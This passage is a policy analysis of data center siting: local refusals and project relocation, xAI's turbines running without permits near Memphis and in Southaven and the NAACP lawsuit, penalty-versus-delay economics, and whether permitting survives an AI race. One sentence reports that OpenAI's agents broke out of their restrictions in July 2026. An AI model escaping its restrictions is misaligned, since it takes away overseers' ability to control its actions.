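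Other developers keep the same site but shrink the project. Vermaland cut its La Osa project in Pinal County, Arizona, from 59 data center buildings to 11, according to the Washington Examiner's *Data center developer cuts 80% of massive Arizona project after backlash* (2026). The smaller version failed too, as Holland & Hart's *The Land Use Lesson at La Osa Energy Center* explains. In Utah, the developer of the Stratos project halved its plans after many residents paid $15 each to file comments opposing a water transfer to the site, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026).

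According to Bisnow, the Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia would have been one of the world's largest data center clusters, with two developers planning 34 buildings and 1.7 gigawatts. A state appeals court blocked its rezoning in March 2026. E&E News' *Two stunning defeats shake Virginia's data center capital* reports that county leaders rejected a second huge project just to the north about a week after the last Gateway developer gave up its appeal. Both Gateway developers also build in other states, so companies that might have rented space at the Gateway could rent it elsewhere.

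### What the trackers count

The published totals show how many projects stopped but not how many started again elsewhere. Gutierrez's study lists 46 projects, worth between $137 billion and $172 billion, that local opposition stopped or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026. Developers withdrew 20 of them before a vote, and 14 were stuck in court, under a moratorium or in unresolved debate. Officials formally denied seven. Three more faced a new zoning ban, and developers withdrew and revised another three. These categories total 47, so one project probably appears twice.

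None of the study's categories covers relocation. If a developer withdrew a project and refiled it with another government, the study counts one cancellation. It therefore includes Tract's first campus but not the second. It also includes Project Blue, although work on that site had begun a month before the study's cutoff date. Only 15 of the 46 projects had disclosed their capacity, about 8.2 gigawatts in total. Tract's second campus alone is supposed to reach 1.8 gigawatts, so replacements could offset a large part of the capacity the study records as lost.

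Developers often withdraw an application to keep a project alive. Google withdrew a plan in Indianapolis minutes before the council's decisive vote in September 2025, which let it reapply after three months instead of the year required after a denial. Supervisors in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, voted 5 to 2 against letting the developer Balico withdraw, then 6 to 1 against its rezoning request.

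Other trackers have the same gap. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* counts at least 25 cancellations in 2025 and nearly 100 projects that faced some opposition, but a site's cancellation is little evidence of what its customer did next. The Insider, a Russian-language news outlet, reports that an independent review for the city of Colorado Springs found almost no national data on what different local rules achieve.

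A proper count would have to follow the customer instead of the developer. Suppose a cloud company loses a planned lease in Arizona and rents the same capacity in Ohio from a different landlord. Records would show a canceled project in Arizona and an apparently unrelated opening in Ohio. Nondisclosure agreements and shell companies often hide who the customer is, so researchers could not easily link the two. The reported cases are biased in both directions. Local reporters notice when a developer reappears in the next county, which makes visible moves look common, but they have almost no way to notice when a customer moves quietly.

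Each refusal also leaves developers fewer places to go. Oregon City, Oregon, imposed a 120-day halt in November 2026 although no data center had applied there. The Insider reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has promised to stop new approvals until the state passes laws to protect residents. Texas has been the obvious destination for projects refused elsewhere, so a lasting halt there would do more than many county bans to delay projects rather than just move them.

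### Why training can move further than cloud services

A training campus can go anywhere that has enough land and power, good fiber connections and a government willing to approve it. The chips have to be close to one another because they constantly exchange partial results, but the campus can be far from the developer. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a request to a data center 2,000 kilometers away spends about 20 milliseconds on the round trip. That delay does not matter for training, because the developer copies the data to the site beforehand and only needs the finished model at the end.

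Ordinary cloud services are harder to move. Banks and large websites keep matching copies of their data in several nearby buildings, so one can take over immediately if another fails. Every update takes noticeably longer if the buildings are hundreds of kilometers apart. New cloud data centers therefore tend to be built near existing ones, even in northern Virginia, where Phillips-Robins and colleagues report waits of up to seven years for a grid connection.

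Chatbots fall somewhere in between. A long answer takes several seconds to generate, so users would hardly notice 20 milliseconds of extra travel time, and much of this inference could also run far away. But laws or contracts require some customers to keep their data in a particular country.

Refusals in crowded suburbs therefore mostly affect services tied to a location. Training, which matters more for a takeoff, can go to remote places with fewer neighbors. OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts of its campus in Abilene, Texas, running after 13 months. The main limit on where training can go is its size, because few places can supply a gigawatt to one customer. A developer that loses such a site may wait years for another, as could happen to Oracle and OpenAI in New Mexico.

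### What other countries can offer

Projects would take longer in most allied countries than in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 34 months from approval to first operation in the United Kingdom and 40 in South Korea, compared with 24 in the United States. Waits for a grid connection reach seven years in Germany and ten in the Netherlands. One American company opened a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

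Some projects do move between countries. Developers are reportedly turning from Germany to Belgium, another democracy, because the German grid is so congested. But allied countries could not quickly absorb a large share of American construction. All the major AI data centers publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in hosting very large AI sites, but a year later nobody had started building one.

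AI projects move faster in the Gulf states. In the United Arab Emirates, officials can order state-owned utilities to put them first. In Carnegie's financial model, a 100-megawatt site there is worth 3.5% more than an American one, excluding the risk of war. OpenAI's Stargate program has a $30 billion site under construction in Abu Dhabi.

War has since become the main risk. In early March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). In April Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle site in the UAE, which the UAE denied. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also released a video threatening Stargate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage.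 The fighting also disrupted the ports that bring in building materials.

In the model, a company facing a one-year delay in the United States would do better to move to the UAE in a short war, but not in a long one. The American delay costs about 5.5% of the site's value. In a short war, with six months of delay and somewhat higher insurance and shipping costs, the UAE site is worth 1.7% less than an American one that opens on time. In a long war, it is worth 7.8% less. Both scenarios are illustrative, and they ignore the chance that a missile destroys the chips. The company could also avoid the choice by finding another American site.

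US export controls limit how many chips a project can take abroad. In October 2023 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to ship the most capable AI chips to dozens more countries, including the Gulf states. In November 2025 it let G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The Abilene campus ran about 100,000 chips of the previous version on a little more than 200 megawatts, so 35,000 GB300s would need roughly 70 megawatts. That is well below what a frontier training site uses, though later licenses could raise the total.

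If a county board in Virginia refuses to rezone a farm for a frontier AI campus, the project can therefore move to Abu Dhabi only if federal officials license the chip exports, and they can attach conditions to the licenses. This safeguard depends on their willingness to use it, and an administration that wanted the Gulf sites built could grant licenses freely.

**China.** For the same reason, American developers who are refused a permit cannot move their best chips to China. Chinese developers could keep building while American ones waited, but they are limited by a shortage of chips rather than by approvals. China held only about 14% of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect it to make 1 to 2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026.

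### What "less careful" means

Some people who warn that blocked projects will move to less careful places mean places with weaker rules on pollution, water and noise. These rules vary between American states and counties, but the Clean Air Act applies in all of them, and a project's second site can have stricter terms than its first, as Project Blue's did on water. Lax environmental rules can harm people who live near a project, but they do not make an AI model more dangerous.

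Laws that oversee AI models mostly apply to the developer, wherever it trains them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing, and the largest of them must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the company is based. To do business in both California and the EU, OpenAI would have to follow both laws whether it trained a model in Texas, Finland or Abu Dhabi. Moving a data center from Virginia to Texas therefore has almost no effect on how closely governments oversee the models trained there.

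Location still matters in some ways. Inspectors need permission to enter a building, and an American or European regulator might not get it abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect host governments to have a substantial say in which safety evaluations developers must carry out, although they give the first claim to the developers' home countries. Host governments mostly don't use this power at present, so a project that moves abroad more often avoids a possible check than an existing one.

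Political accountability, the third kind of care, means that people can find out what their government has agreed to and remove the officials responsible. Voters can do this in Festus and Buckeye, but not in the UAE, where an unelected government would control the power supply and could demand access to the site. The UAE approves data centers quickly but has weak accountability, though models trained there could still be subject to American export conditions. Germany has strong accountability and connects data centers slowly. A single ranking of countries from careful to careless would hide these differences.

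Accountability can vary within a country too. Gutierrez found that people living near the 46 stopped projects were close to the American average in race and income. Only four of the projects were in places the EPA would flag for a high concentration of people of color, and only two in places it would flag for low incomes. The EPA flags the top 20% of communities, so both numbers are lower than expected if projects had been stopped at random across the country. Poorer communities may have less money and time to organize, so refusals elsewhere could leave them with more of the construction. But the study does not cover where developers proposed or built data centers, so it cannot show whether this has happened.

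### What happened when pollution rules differed

No study has measured how much building moves when a place refuses data centers. The closest evidence comes from economists' research on pollution havens, places with weak environmental rules that attract dirty industries. It gives much better support to the claim that strict rules push some production elsewhere than to the far stronger claim that differences in rules largely determine where dirty industries operate.

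The Clean Air Act provides a useful test because it imposes tougher requirements in counties that fail national air quality standards. Becker and Henderson (2000), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries*, used data on American plants from 1963 to 1992 and found that failing a standard reduced the expected number of new plants in polluting industries by 26 to 45%. Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, estimated that between 1972 and 1987 these counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in such industries, compared with counties that met the standards. Because a factory that moved counts as a loss in one county and a gain in another, the estimates don't measure how much production the country lost.

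Moves abroad were smaller. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and found that tougher air rules led the affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%. The companies did not favor developing countries, where one would expect the weakest rules. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, found a larger effect for some industries. In the 20 industries whose regulatory costs rose most, those costs explained more than half of the growth in trade with Canada and Mexico between 1977 and 1986.

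Displacement could be stronger for data centers than for these factories. A pollution rule raises a plant's costs, whereas a refused rezoning stops the project at that site, and a year's delay costs an AI company far more than most factories pay to control their emissions. But federal controls on chip exports make it harder to move a data center overseas than it was to move a chemical plant to Canada, which did not require a federal license for the equipment. The evidence from factories therefore suggests that blocked projects are likely to move to other American counties, and that a large move overseas is less likely, at least while those controls last.

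## Building first and seeking permits later: xAI in Memphis and Southaven

The estimates so far assume that a developer without a permit either waits or builds somewhere else. It can also build anyway and deal with the law afterwards. The best-documented example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now belongs to SpaceX and appears in some sources as SpaceXAI. Its opponents say it built two gas plants near Memphis without the required permits, first in Tennessee and then just across the state line in Mississippi. xAI says the law did not require the permits, and no court has yet found it liable.

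Much of this account comes from the NAACP, the civil rights organization that is suing the company. Its dates and turbine counts rest mostly on emails to state regulators, satellite images and aerial photographs. Its pollution figures are estimates of what the turbines could emit, and the court has not yet tested them.

### Memphis: 35 turbines, then a permit for 15

An xAI subsidiary leased an industrial site in southwest Memphis in March 2024 for the data center now called Colossus 1. By August, the data center was running on 16 gas turbines with a capacity of about 105 megawatts, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). The company had not applied for an air permit before starting them. By the end of March 2025, the site allegedly had 35 turbines with a capacity of 421 megawatts.

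xAI relied on an exemption that let it run turbines for up to 364 days without a permit, as The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company* explains. In June 2025 the county health department was still considering an application for 15 turbines. The company said these would have equipment to reduce pollution, and it pointed to the jobs and local taxes that the project brought. It eventually removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*. The permit limits the site to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog, each year.

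The law therefore reduced the pollution xAI could legally emit in Memphis. But the data center had been running on turbines for at least ten months before the permit arrived, so the permit process did little to delay its computing.

The NAACP alleges that Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, told a meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1. The NAACP took this to mean more unpermitted turbines. Mayo could have meant the building design, but the next project did begin in much the same way as Colossus 1.

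### Southaven: from an email to running turbines

In July 2025 another xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought land in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the company's second data center, Colossus 2. On July 25 Mayo emailed the state's environmental agency about plans to generate power there. Four days later the agency replied that the turbines were exempt from permits because they were "mobile" (each would stay on a flatbed trailer) and "temporary" (each would be there for less than 12 months). The first three turbines were on the site by August 1.

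Aerial photographs from October 31 showed 18 turbines, at least nine of them running. Nine more followed in December, bringing the total to 27 turbines and 495 megawatts.

The dispute is mainly about whether the turbines are "mobile". Mississippi's rules exempt mobile sources of pollution, a term the Clean Air Act generally uses for things that pollute while moving, such as cars and trains. Federal standards treat a turbine as stationary if it doesn't move under its own power and isn't meant to move while it works, even if it sits on a vehicle. The NAACP also argues that Mississippi's rules contain no exemption for equipment on site for less than a year. In its request for an injunction, it described turbines that weigh 200,000 pounds and are more than 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). The company had also laid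 concrete pads and installed transformers and gas lines, which the NAACP considers signs of a long stay.

Without the exemption, the plant would have needed the permit required for sites that could emit at least 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. To get it, the company would have had to model the plant's effect on local air, let the public comment, and install the best available pollution controls. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Only the smaller turbine models had equipment that removes most of these gases.

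A second plant planned for the same land suggests how much the permit process can change a plant's emissions. MZX Tech applied for its permit on August 22, 2025, three weeks after the first turbines arrived, and received it on March 11, 2026. The permit allows 41 permanent turbines with 1,200 megawatts of capacity and limits them to 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Per megawatt, that is about a tenth of what the 27 trailer-mounted turbines could allegedly emit. The permit does not cover those 27 turbines.

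The approval took less than seven months, which is quick for a power plant of that size. The NAACP quotes emails between federal and state officials about a "rush to get this permit finalized". Opponents challenged the permit, but the state permit board upheld it after a two-day hearing in November (Ireland 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

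### Growth during the dispute

In January 2026 the EPA contradicted the state's view that such turbines are mobile, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. Nearly two weeks later, thermal drone images showed unpermitted turbines still running, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP.

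On February 13 the NAACP gave the company, the state and the EPA the 60 days' notice required before it could sue. According to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company added six turbines between March 3 and April 14, the day the NAACP sued. The site had 59 turbines in July, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports, and 69 by October.

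The first turbines would have reached the state's 12-month limit in August 2026. The state let xAI run some of them for five more months because the permanent turbines were late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The company has said it will remove all 69 turbines by July 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. If it does, the temporary plant will have lasted almost two years.

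### The lawsuit and the national security argument

The NAACP claims that xAI built and ran the plant without an ordinary state construction permit, without the stricter permit for major sources of pollution, and without meeting federal rules on hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde. To show that the pollution affects its members, it describes members including a nurse who rents a home less than a mile away and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. It wants the court to impose penalties and to stop the turbines until they have permits and pollution controls.

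On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continued. The court scheduled the hearing for August 24.

In June the Department of Justice filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), which asked to join the suit as a plaintiff alongside the NAACP and then to dismiss it. The Clean Air Act lets the government join any citizen suit. The department argued that this includes a right to end the suit, because Congress meant private parties to supplement official enforcement, not override it.

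The department also made a constitutional argument. The penalties in these suits go almost entirely to the US Treasury, not to the people who breathe the pollution. The department said that asking a court to punish someone on the public's behalf is the president's job, so a private group should not be able to do it when the president objects.

It objected on national security grounds. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a declaration that Grok, the AI model that xAI runs at its data centers, had helped American forces send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours. He warned that limits on the energy or computing behind Grok would severely affect military tools. Mississippi also opposed the suit, saying that a shutdown would immediately disrupt the state's economy.

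The declaration is good evidence that the military uses Grok, but weaker evidence that it needs every turbine in Southaven, since the same data center also serves a public chatbot. The department argued that courts cannot review the government's decision to drop an enforcement case, so the judge had to dismiss the suit whatever she thought of the reasons.

### The rulings of October 2026

On October 19 Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to dismiss it. She found no reasonable reading of the Clean Air Act that would let the government end a citizen suit on its own. She reasoned that the EPA is a main enforcer of the act, but that Congress also wanted people to be able to sue when federal and state officials decline to act. She did not consider the national security concerns relevant to that question. An appeals court had earlier refused to pause the case, noting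 that she had not yet decided the issue.

On October 30 she rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case, in a 28-page opinion that The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* describes. xAI had made three arguments:

- **The turbines are mobile.** Brown disagreed because of their size and because they neither move under their own power nor are meant to move while running.
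- **The NAACP has no right to sue.** She found that the Clean Air Act allows it to bring this kind of case.
- **Citizen suits are unconstitutional.** She held that the plaintiffs sue in their own names over harm to themselves, so they are not using the president's powers. The penalties can help them, even though the Treasury receives the money, because penalties discourage further violations. The Supreme Court accepted that reasoning in an earlier case, which the Justice Department says it hopes to see overturned.

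The ruling on mobile sources removes xAI's main defense unless a higher court disagrees, but the rulings do not decide whether xAI broke the law or what it would owe. The state's exemption letter does not bind a federal court. The state's environmental agency told Mississippi Today that it was not a party to the case and that the order was "not binding upon the agency", according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*.

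Before the rulings, the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* that a win for the NAACP would confirm, for other projects too, that residents can sue even after a state agency has approved a company's conduct. That result is not yet secure, because on November 30 the government asked the court for permission to appeal the refusal to dismiss the suit, according to Setty (2026), *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*.

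Earthjustice's list of rulings in late November included no decision on the injunction. Almost 16 months after the first turbines arrived, no court had ordered xAI to turn any of them off.

### What a violation costs and what waiting costs

The NAACP asks for penalties of up to $124,426 a day. Whether that would discourage a company from building first depends partly on the cost of waiting. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American data center $543 million, or about $1.5 million a day. At the same rate per megawatt, a 495-megawatt site would lose about $7.4 million a day.

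The penalty depends on how many violations the court counts, because the Clean Air Act sets a maximum fine per violation per day. The court has not decided whether the whole plant is one violation or each turbine is a separate one.

| How the court counts violations | Maximum penalty per day | Share of the daily cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole plant | $124,426 | 1.7% |
| One for each of the three claims | $373,278 | 5% |
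| One for each of the 27 turbines | $3.4 million | 46% |
| One for each turbine under each claim | $10.1 million | 137% |

With one violation a day, a year of maximum penalties would total about $45 million, while waiting a year would cost about $2.7 billion. Counting each turbine as a separate violation makes the penalty serious, but it still recovers less than half of what the company saved. Adding turbines does not change that proportion much, because each one increases both the penalty and the saving. On these figures, a penalty of $124,426 a day exceeds a turbine's daily value only if the turbine produces less than about 8 megawatts, and the smallest at Southaven produces 13.

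These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The cost of delay rises in proportion to the size of the site.
- xAI earns about as much from its chips as the owner in the Carnegie model.
- All 495 megawatts reach the data center. If only three quarters do, the cost of waiting falls to about $5.5 million a day.
- Without the turbines, the chips would have had no other power.

The last assumption favors the conclusion that breaking the rules pays, because waiting would have cost xAI less if it could have bought some power from the grid or rented computing elsewhere. The Carnegie model also gives higher daily costs for shorter delays, about $9.7 million a day for a three-month delay. With any of these changes, a single daily penalty would still be small compared with the daily cost of waiting.

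The actual penalty could be much lower than the maximum. The Clean Air Act requires judges to consider a company's good faith, and xAI can point out that the state told it no permit was necessary. Judges must also consider how much money the company saved by violating the law, but they cannot exceed the maximum to recover it.

An injunction would cost a company far more than a fine. At more than $2 billion a year in revenue for every 100 megawatts, shutting down 495 megawatts would cost about $27 million a day, over 200 times the single daily penalty. Shutting down a running site would also cost more than delaying one, because the company would already have paid for chips that it could otherwise have bought later. A company that expected a judge to order a shutdown within a few weeks would have good reason to wait for its permit.

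The company can keep building while the court considers the request, and a larger plant is harder to shut down. Before granting a preliminary injunction, the judge must weigh the harm to both sides and the public interest. In July 2025, when the land was empty, an order against the turbines would have disrupted almost nothing. By June 2026, Mississippi could argue that it would disrupt the state's economy, and the Pentagon could say it would affect military operations. Brown set the security argument aside when she decided whether the suit could continue, but the government could raise it again when she considers the public interest.

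### Whether other developers build ahead of permits

A second dispute in Southaven, over stormwater permits, involves the same company. State law requires a permit before construction that could wash dirt and chemicals into streams. La Nación reports that in July 2026 state inspectors confirmed MZX Tech had started work on about 30 acres at two sites while its permit applications were pending. One site is for a $20 billion data center. Inspectors thought construction there had begun around the start of the year, and the property's last stormwater permit had expired in 2023.

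This time the state agency that had excused the turbines acted, sending two notices in August in which it threatened the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. The company later told investors that it might owe up to $6.1 million, which equals 244 days at that rate, or about four months at each site. That amount is too small to influence the decision to start a $20 billion project early.

Stack Infrastructure and Oracle, which are developing a campus for OpenAI in New Mexico, asked for air permits before running any turbines, and the site may not have power until 2029. By contrast, xAI had turbines running in Southaven within about three months of writing to the state.

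The two companies may differ in how much legal risk they will take, but their regulators also acted differently. Mississippi told xAI that it could proceed, while New Mexico examined its applicant's figures and found them too optimistic. If Mississippi had refused, xAI might have waited too. We can't tell from these two cases how much of the gap comes from the companies and how much from the states.

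It is also hard to know how often other developers start before they have permits. The case against xAI relied on thermal-camera flights and on emails obtained as public records, and few towns have a national legal group willing to pay for that. A smaller gas plant in a remote county could run without a permit and go unnoticed. The two xAI sites are therefore probably not the only ones, but two cases aren't enough to conclude that the practice is common.

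An EPA proposal may soon make it legal to build some cement pads, wiring and piping before getting an air permit. The NAACP lists similar work among the things xAI did without a permit. The proposal would not let a company run turbines early, but it would let a developer finish more of a site while waiting, and it would make the permit harder to refuse.

### Who gains if only some companies wait

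If some developers wait for permits and others do not, legal friction changes which company is ahead. Suppose a careful developer is three months ahead of a careless one that ignores permits, and permits block a fifth of the careful developer's new compute each year. This delays the careful developer by 53 days a year, so the careless one catches up in about 20 months and then takes the lead.

Permits can delay the most advanced models by at most the gap between the leading company and the fastest company that ignores permits, which is three months in this example. Once the careless developer takes the lead, further delays to the careful one no longer slow the frontier. If a company that ignores permits already leads, permits don't delay the frontier at all.

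This matters for safety only if companies that ignore permits are also less careful with AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published expert grades of developers' safety practices in July and December 2025. xAI received a D both times, Anthropic a C+ both times, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind grades between C- and C+. On that evidence, a rule that slowed the other three but not xAI would have favored the company with the weakest safety practices of the four.

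The grades are a weak guide to actual danger, though. They depend heavily on what companies publish about their testing and policies, and even the best grade was mediocre. OpenAI was among the higher-graded companies, yet its agents broke out of their restrictions in July 2026. The grades also predate the lawsuit and most of the year's progress, so xAI or its rivals may have changed since.

Evidence from one company cannot establish a link between ignoring permits and neglecting AI safety. Meta also received a D in both 2025 rounds, so a proper test would compare how Meta, xAI and the higher-graded developers treat permits at many sites. Some connection is plausible, because a company in a hurry may cut corners on both, and its managers may see both kinds of rules as obstacles. But a company might also obey every air quality rule because its lawyers insist on it and still train models recklessly.

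Large, diversified companies may be more likely to wait for permits. A company that needs approvals in 20 states has more to lose from angering a regulator than one that has most of its computing near a single city. Legal friction would then constrain Microsoft, Google and Amazon more than xAI. Those three build much of the computing that Anthropic and OpenAI use. This is a plausible guess, but confirming it would take evidence from many projects.

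The advantage also depends on how the case ends. If Brown orders the turbines off and the appeals court agrees, other developers will have to consider that a site built without permits could lose power after its chips are installed. If xAI instead runs the turbines until the permanent plant replaces them in July 2027 and then pays a fine, its rivals will learn that building first was cheaper in Southaven.

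## Whether legal friction survives a race

A company that starts its turbines without a permit leaves the permit requirement in place for everyone else, but a government could remove it. Some people who study advanced AI expect governments to do that once they believe they are in a race, because every month of delay would then seem to help a rival. If these people are right, permit requirements could slow AI for years and then disappear when a delay would matter most.

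### Why a rival raises the price of delay

The independent researcher Carl Shulman expects governments to relax legal limits on building when the payoff is much larger than it is for housing. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 podcast interview from 80,000 Hours, he says limits on construction in New York and San Francisco have pushed home prices to several times what homes cost to build. But he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do everything the most productive people can, to start an industrial explosion in which the economy doubles within months.

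Only a few places would have to relax their rules at first. Suppose the United States refused to allow the new factories but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) permitted them, raising its income a hundredfold. Shulman calls a permissive place like this a "regulatory haven". He thinks the UAE would go ahead and that its example would then push stricter countries to change their rules. He thinks military pressure would be stronger still. A far larger robot economy could produce far more weapons, so a government that kept its ordinary rules might be unable to defend itself against one that had dropped them.

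People who doubt that competition would override legal restrictions on AI often point to nuclear power, which many countries have restricted although it is much safer than coal. Shulman replies that too little was at stake to force a change. France gets cheap electricity from its reactors but cannot export it worldwide, and no country lost the Cold War because it had too few power stations. He thinks nuclear weapons are a closer comparison to AI, since every major power either built them or relied on an ally that had them.

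How far a delay sets a country back depends on how fast its rival is growing. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size. One stops growing for six months while it waits for approvals, and the other keeps growing. The table compares today's doubling time for the world economy, about 15 years, with faster ones of the kind Shulman discusses.

| Time for the economy to double | Rival's size after six months, compared with the country that waited |
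|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.02 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

These figures overstate the loss, because approvals never stop all growth and a country could start them early. Still, a six-month delay for hearings that a government can barely notice today would be noticeable to a government in the last row. A fixed approval time slows an industrial explosion most when growth is fastest, which is also when governments would have the most reason to remove it.

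Shulman allows that a slowdown is possible. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that people who had become much richer would care more about safety, and that countries might get better at monitoring agreements. Shulman agreed that growth at full speed would leave voters and diplomats no time to respond. He compared it to electing a British prime minister in 1800 who served through the Industrial Revolution. He had "reasonable hope" that countries would go slower than the maximum, and he thought a significant slowdown could follow if the great powers found ways to calm each other's military fears. Such an agreement would take years of preparation, for example to set up ways of tracking the location of AI chips.

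His argument therefore leaves much more room for a deliberate pause that rivals agree on than for legal friction, which slows one country without giving the others a commitment to match.

Shulman expects AI to supply unlimited cheap lawyers to help developers through the paperwork, but opponents could use the same lawyers to draft objections and lawsuits. No lawyer can shorten a 30-day comment period either. A regulatory haven also needs advanced chips. As long as US export licenses limit how many the UAE can buy, the US can keep its own rules and still stop the UAE from racing ahead. Most importantly, Shulman was describing an economy that AI had already transformed, so the events of 2025 and 2026 test only an early and mild version of his prediction.

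### Federal orders and federal land

The Trump administration already describes AI as a race. In July 2025 it published a plan, *Winning the Race*, together with an executive order on data center permits. According to White & Case's *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development* (2025), the administration complains in the plan that environmental permitting and other regulations make it "almost impossible" to build AI infrastructure. The order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), opens by describing data centers as part of an effort to move the country "further into the lead" on technologies essential to national security. This is close to the reasoning Shulman expects from governments.

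The order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, as well as related energy projects and chip factories. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) says the Commerce Secretary will offer these projects loans, grants and tax incentives. The order also extends to them FAST-41, a federal process that tracks and speeds up permits for large infrastructure. But many parts of the order require agencies to change regulations, which is slow and likely to bring lawsuits, as Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* (2025) warned.

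Even if agencies carried out all of the order, it would speed up only federal decisions, and states and counties make most decisions about a site.

Developers can get around county boards by building on federal land. The Biden administration began opening this land to data centers and the Trump administration continued, according to TechRadar's *Public lands belong in public hands*. The Energy Department has offered sites in Kentucky and Ohio, and the investment company Brookfield is pursuing a large campus at a nuclear enrichment plant in Kentucky. Carlyle and CyrusOne are developing projects on Army property in Texas and Utah. American Journal News, a partisan outlet that favors Democrats, says in *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) that the Trump administration wants such projects partly to bypass state and local opposition.

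Opponents have responded in Congress. On November 11, Representative Maxine Dexter, an Oregon Democrat, introduced H.R. 11002, which would stop developers from using certain federal land for data centers without congressional approval. It has 13 Democratic cosponsors. According to TechRadar, the bill applies to Forest Service and Interior Department land, so it would not cover the Energy Department and Army sites where companies already have plans. Representative Rashida Tlaib of Michigan introduced a separate ban in July, which House Republicans blocked. She plans to revive it after Democrats take control of the House in January.

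The federal government has been more cautious about overruling states and counties on where data centers go. *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department adviser said at a November event that his agency had explored guidance on data center development, which each state could choose whether to adopt. An AT&T executive at the same event argued for federal permitting rules that would override conflicting state requirements.

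The administration has tried harder to override state laws on AI itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The leading House bill on the subject would have limited what states can require of AI developers, and one of its two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to remain in force.

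Some state legislatures, including West Virginia's, have taken power away from their counties, but few others are likely to follow. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that state override worked for housing but probably won't work for data centers because they are so unpopular. Collins's *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (2026) found in June that state bills to restrict data centers were struggling while towns and councils were succeeding. But two large states imposed pauses within the next two months.

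### New York's pause

After the veto of Maine's bill, LD 307, New York became the first state with a statewide pause when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) reported that nobody could build large data centers there for up to a year, but the order is narrower than that.

New York's order pauses environmental permits that the state's conservation department has discretion to refuse, for data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts. According to National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, a project can still go ahead if it needs only local zoning and building permits, if the department had accepted its application as complete before July 14, or if it mainly serves manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. The pause lasts until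 another state agency finishes a study of how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Governor Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

The order also calls for a framework to help towns negotiate benefits from developers. State officials must consider a fund through which data center companies would pay up front for grid improvements, according to National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). These steps prepare the state to accept data centers on better terms.

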